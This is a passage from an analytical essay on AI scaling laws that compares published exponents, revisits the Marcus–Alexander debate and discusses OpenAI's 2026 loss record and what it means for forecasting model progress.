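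This shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none, although power laws in the data may still set the exponent for language. But Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the exponent for model size fell as they trained models on more complex artificial text, which is hard to reconcile with fixed exponents. It was 0.98 when each token depended only on the one before, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for text from a two-layer transformer. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout.

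The published exponents for data in natural language do not agree either:

| Source | Text | Data exponent | Cut in removable loss from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, measured | Web pages | 0.095 | 20% (of the whole loss, as the formula has no floor) |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, derived | Wikipedia | 0.141 | 28% |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, derived | TinyStories | 0.185 | 35% |
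| Hoffmann and colleagues, measured | Chinchilla's training text | 0.28 | 48% |
| Liu and Gore, derived | Any | 0.333 | 54% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, re-fit | Chinchilla's training text | 0.366 | 57% |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, measured on two-layer models | Filtered web pages | 0.511 | 69% |

Some of the spread in exponents comes from the fitting method. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor can halve a fitted exponent. Liu and Gore suggest that the exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues describe early training and that the steeper one-third law takes over later. That would reconcile the two theories, but a forecast fitted to early training would then get the later slope wrong.

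In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) agree with Marcus that scaling laws lack the status of physical laws, but they still think the general pattern is useful for planning. They note that physical laws have "centuries of precise experimental evidence" behind them and that scaling exponents are not necessarily universal. An exponent can depend on how researchers prepare the data and on whether the network learns new features or relies on those it started with. They add that the power-law form itself may be an artifact of fitting too few types of curve.

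Barkeshli and colleagues give a reason for that doubt. When they fitted the Chinchilla data separately at each model size, the data exponent mostly ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, though the Chinchilla formula assumes a single value. A small neural network also predicted held-out losses with almost half the formula's squared error.

Even a correctly derived scaling law would depend on its premises. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the network quickly learns to use everything within its horizon. They expect shallow networks to fail at this, and think some undiscovered design might beat their exponent. Liu and Gore's exponents depend on softmax and on text being fairly predictable. The ideal gas law also depends on its premises, and scaling laws need not remain unexplained, so this reply weakens Marcus's contrast with physics. It doesn't yet justify long extrapolations, because the candidate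 theories give different accounts of what sets the exponent. These theories also explain only loss, so they don't address his complaint about comprehension.

### Mistakes that later models stopped making

Marcus debated that complaint in 2022 with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had predicted that updates would quickly fix many flaws in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. As evidence, he cited Marcus's lists of mistakes by GPT models. Later versions no longer made most of those mistakes.

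Marcus agreed that the probability of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think the underlying problem, the lack of "cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically the same architecture with more data, he and Ernest Davis would need only a day with it to find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

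Alexander counted a flaw as fixed when a new version got the old example right, while Marcus would count it as fixed only when people who tried could no longer find new examples of the same kind. Both can be right about the same model. Someone who puts 400 questions to a model that answers 80% correctly will find about 80 failures, and about 20 if it answers 95% correctly. A bet on whether failures exist would have the same outcome in both cases, so it can't be used to measure the improvement.

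Alexander's evidence also has weaknesses. Marcus's lists consisted of questions that a model had already failed, and a model that answers partly at random will get some of those right on a second attempt without having improved. Developers may also train on published examples. A better test would use new questions of the same kind, written before the new model comes out. Even when a later model does correct a mistake, that doesn't show that its size was the reason, since later models also had different post-training.

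Alexander's larger argument was that the burden of proof lay with Marcus. Suppose that GPT-2 scored 20% on an ideal test of reasoning and GPT-3 scored 40%. Since Marcus could not name a type of problem that such models would never solve, Alexander asked why he expected scores to stop rising before 100%. In response to the objection that the models lack a world model, Alexander suspected that people don't have a separate faculty for it either. He thought that pattern-matching might develop into world-modeling as a brain or a network grows. He put some of Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

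Marcus could fairly answer that two rising scores fit a curve that levels off at 70% as well as they fit one that reaches 100%. Alexander would not have disagreed, since he was objecting to Marcus's certainty and called himself "close to 50-50" on whether scale would be enough.

Unlike most people in this debate, Alexander gave probabilities for his predictions. He saw a 97% chance that a deep-learning language model Marcus would admit was significantly better would appear before 2030, and a 66% chance that one would appear by then that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He thought it 90% likely that the first artificial general intelligence would descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3, but only 40% likely that it would need no further paradigm shifts beyond the bare minimum. These forecasts partly answer Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint that the strong scaling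 hypothesis is unfalsifiable. The first prediction is hard to dispute now that Marcus has praised the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Alexander also gave a 66% chance that general intelligence would arrive without the deliberate addition of the hybrid systems Marcus favors. This prediction will be harder to score, because Marcus has already stressed that the Riemann proof relied on Lean, a rule-based program.

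### New methods when an old one slows

*Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) argues that progress can continue even if every method eventually stops producing gains. The essay was published on 1 December but written about a year earlier. The journalist Garrison Lovely counts three supposed walls: Marcus's 2022 essay, the reports of slowing progress in late 2024, and the disappointment over GPT-5 in 2025. Measured capabilities kept rising through all three.

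Lovely argues that gains from any one idea follow an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Researchers are always testing other ideas, and the successive curves add up to a smooth rise. Moore's law worked this way. People who predicted its end were often right that a particular technique, such as printing circuits with a given wavelength of light, was near its limit, but engineers moved on to another. The wall of late 2024 roughly coincided with the release of o1.

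This is a good reply to anyone who infers a general halt in progress from the slowing of pretraining. But it is a weaker basis for forecasting than a scaling law, because no formula predicts when the next method will arrive or how much it will add. Airliners got faster through a similar succession, from propellers to jets. The next step, supersonic flight, worked but cost too much, and most airliners today cruise no faster than those of the 1960s. Lovely grants that the process can't go on forever and that Moore's law has slowed to a three-year cycle.

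Patel and Han measured how much two of these sources of progress contributed. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using combinations of them. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Improvements in data made training twelve times more efficient, and improvements in model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so together they would make training about 44 times more efficient.

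A developer with no more chips than in 2019 could therefore have made a great deal of progress. However, these were very small training runs, and Patel and Han give reasons to think the balance differs at the frontier. Small models have little capacity, so careful filtering helps them more than it would help large ones. Much research on model design also went into making huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits, so a comparison of small runs misses most of its benefit.

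The result also offers only limited reassurance about a shortage of text, because better filtering draws on the same internet and developers can filter a fixed collection only so far. Patel and Han write that if synthetic data adds little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no active reason to expect this. Liu and Gore are more hopeful because, in their theory, training runs short of steps before it runs short of text, and developers could add steps by reusing data. Patel and Han cite evidence that training for dozens of passes on a strictly filtered collection gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. The two views are compatible if a few passes help and many don't, but then reuse only postpones the shortage.

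Marcus's charge that the industry has redefined "scaling" applies to this reply more than to any other. Altman, for example, called pretraining the "old world", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring "new scientific knowledge"*. Yet at Stanford in 2026 he said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He offered a model's disproof of a mathematical conjecture as evidence of what language models can do, but the disproof is not evidence about the pretraining formula.

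The broader claim, that some combination of more compute and better methods will keep producing better models, has a good record, but attempts to express it as a formula have been loose. *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever?* quotes Altman's version, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Under this rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, whether the developer uses them for training or for answering questions. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether the amounts are equal.

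## What the trends did, and what that means for forecasts

Leading developers rarely published their models' losses, so for years people relied on benchmark scores and rumors to argue about whether scaling had stalled. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's losses for 13 base models, which are models that have finished pretraining but not post-training. The series starts with GPT-3.5 and ends in late 2026. He wanted developers to agree on limits tied to loss, and he acknowledged that the figures would help OpenAI's competitors.

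### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI measured every model on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-4 was in between, at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, compared with 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. All these losses are below the floor of 1.69 in the Chinchilla formula, but that floor is for Chinchilla's training text, and code is much more predictable.

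Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted the losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. METR now puts the ratio anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the earlier trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

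The slower slope also fits the period before 2026 poorly. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.08, which is more than three years of progress at 0.022 a year, so most of the early decline came at the start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

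This partly vindicates Marcus. He had no loss figures when he wrote in 2024 that returns were diminishing, but the loss of OpenAI's main models had stopped improving much. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI had called it Orion during development, and reports of Orion's slow progress were part of Marcus's evidence. A larger training run therefore seems to have lowered the loss, even though people who used the model were underwhelmed. The flat stretch shows that OpenAI went a long time without releasing a much better predictor, but not that more compute had stopped producing one.

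### A forecast that failed upward

Someone who had these figures in February 2026 and extended the old line by nine months would have forecast a fall of about 0.017. The new line gives a fall of about 0.117.

| | Old slope | New slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss per year | 0.022 | 0.156 |
| Fall over the nine months to November 2026 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| Time to get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 | 2.7 years | Under 5 months |

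Marcus was right that a fitted trend can stop holding without warning. But he was cautioning people who expected too much progress, and this extrapolation failed because it predicted too little. A forecaster who lowered the estimate further because of his essays would have been less accurate.

The last row of the table matters for current forecasts because Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss is between about 0.68 and 0.70, as overfeed.news reports. Whether the loss reaches that range in months or years depends on which slope continues, which in turn depends on why the slope changed.

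### Why the line may have bent

One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, not OpenAI. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

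The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reads the Anthropic data differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's capability scores began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistance for that. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. That would explain the capability scores but not OpenAI's loss, which measures models before any reinforcement learning.

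gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation for OpenAI's loss in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The date fits METR's break well. gw suggests that OpenAI then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime to train successively larger models. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest training runs take three or four months, which would fit in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

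gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and not as an established fact, which seems right. It needs only human research and more chips, and it explains the flat stretch as well as the steep one. Pachocki's own forecast also fits it. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI had already caused such an avalanche in pretraining, he would have had less reason to put it in the future. But AI could still have contributed to the gains of 2026, and the published losses can't separate its share from the rest.

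The bend might also be partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI concedes the amount of held-out text is small. He also raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for it. If each new token covered 5% more code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, because each prediction would cover more text. A real improvement of 0.05 would then have looked like no change. This could make the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was, but it can't explain a steep fall that began nearly two years after the change.

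Ord also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that newer models train with more emphasis on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. He used code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all dating from after the models' training. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his results about capability hardly depended on which he used. This makes the objection less worrying, though OpenAI's models may have shifted toward code more than these did.

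Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is a partial check on all of these explanations. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog only at OpenAI would produce this difference, but an artefact of OpenAI's test would not explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because each measures loss on its own text.

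The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the slope should flatten once it has used up the old ideas and the spare chips. If AI is doing the research, the slope may stay steep or get steeper. Nine months of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why dates can't test the scaling law

None of this shows whether the law relating compute to loss held. Suppose a developer's models follow the Chinchilla formula exactly, with its published constants. If the developer trains each model with Chinchilla's compute budget for two years, the loss stays at 1.94. If it then multiplies its compute by 30 in a single year, dividing the increase equally between parameters and data, the loss falls to about 1.84. A chart of loss by date would show a plateau and then a sudden drop, although the formula never changed.

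Conversely, a scaling law could fail while the yearly trend continued smoothly, because a better training recipe happened to make up the difference. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's record as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau. This is correct as a description of OpenAI's recent models. But he says he would love to see the same results plotted against training compute, and without that plot nobody outside OpenAI can say how much compute each improvement took.

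A smaller company has published a plot of that kind. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives losses for four training runs that used roughly $10^{21}$, $10^{22}$, $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ operations. Magic measures loss in bits per byte of text, which avoids the problem of different tokens. On private code, the four losses are 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. The first two steps each cut the loss by 9 or 10%, as a power law would, but the last step cut it by only 4%. On research papers and mathematics problems, the last step also brought less than half the improvement of the one before.

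That is what the beginning of a bend would look like. It could also come from uneven steps in compute, since the runs' names give only the nearest power of ten, or from a final run with poorly chosen settings. Four points are too few to tell which explanation is right. Still, these data, unlike OpenAI's, are the right kind for testing Marcus's second claim, that the laws will run out.

Magic's results also show why one can't infer a model's compute from its loss. The company reports that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about 50 times less compute. A chart of loss against date would show the same loss for both models.

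### Capability sped up at a different time

The rise from GPT-4o's score of 127 to o3's 149 is still the clearest case of capability improving without any change in loss. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in The Rupture Brief, most of that gain had already come with o1, which scored 142.5 with almost the same loss as GPT-4o, about 0.904. These scores combine many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gets about 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, about 150. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A shared base model would explain the equal losses. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that most OpenAI models are modifications of one another, built on a small number of base models.

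The same thing happened across the industry. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public index of this kind, finds that the best available score rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Anyone forecasting capability from that loss would have predicted almost no progress just as the pace more than doubled.

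The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching break. In a research note that Techkoll summarizes, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. Under this hypothesis, progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model predicts no better, and OpenAI's models have differed in how much of their strength came from that skill and how much from better prediction.

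Among those of Ivanov's 19 models that had the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about half (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved overall. The models span only 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, even a perfect forecast of loss would miss about half of the improvement in capability.

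It would also leave open what a model could do at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 specifies the losses in advance but not the capabilities, so it only partly meets Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's demand for a testable prediction.

### Choosing between curves

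Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is an unusually careful attempt to find the right curve for AI capability. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures of progress, from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date (the fastest). They fitted each curve to the early data only, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Forecasters need this kind of test because a flexible curve can match the past very well and still predict badly.

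Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Overall, two straight lines described the trends best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then rose roughly two to three times as fast as the other.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any single measure, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. Nobody could have fitted the steeper line before September 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet.

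The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The speed-up may therefore be narrower than the headline result, which fits Marcus's doubts about fields that lack such checks.

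More than one trend can fit the same few data points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's capability scores and found that the scores fit quite well with a one-time jump, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That acceleration is milder than a doubling and would lead to lower forecasts.

The scale on which a trend is plotted can also mislead. METR's time horizon measures software tasks by how long they take people, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Forecasters usually plot it on a logarithmic axis, which treats every tenfold increase as equal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A series of models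 that improved steadily would therefore appear to progress quickly from 3 minutes to 30 and then slow down.

### Questions to ask before extending a trend

1. Which relation does the line describe? A fit of loss to compute can support a forecast of the loss from a planned training run. It can't say what the model will be able to do, or when a company will be able to afford it.
2. What drives it? A trend that rests on a backlog of ideas ends when the backlog does. One that rests on spending depends on investors, and one that rests on AI-assisted research could feed on itself.
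3. How far past the data does the forecast go? The steep part of OpenAI's record covers nine months, so a forecast for the end of 2027 would extend it by more than its own length.
4. Does another curve fit about as well? If so, the forecaster should work out both answers and report the gap, even when it is as wide as the one between five months and 2.7 years.
5. What could break the trend upward, and what could break it downward? AI systems that discover better ways to pretrain their successors could steepen OpenAI's line again. A shortage of chips could flatten it, and so could a decision to stop. OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, as The Rupture Brief reports, and Pachocki wants developers to hold at agreed losses until they can monitor their models better. No fitted curve has a term for that.
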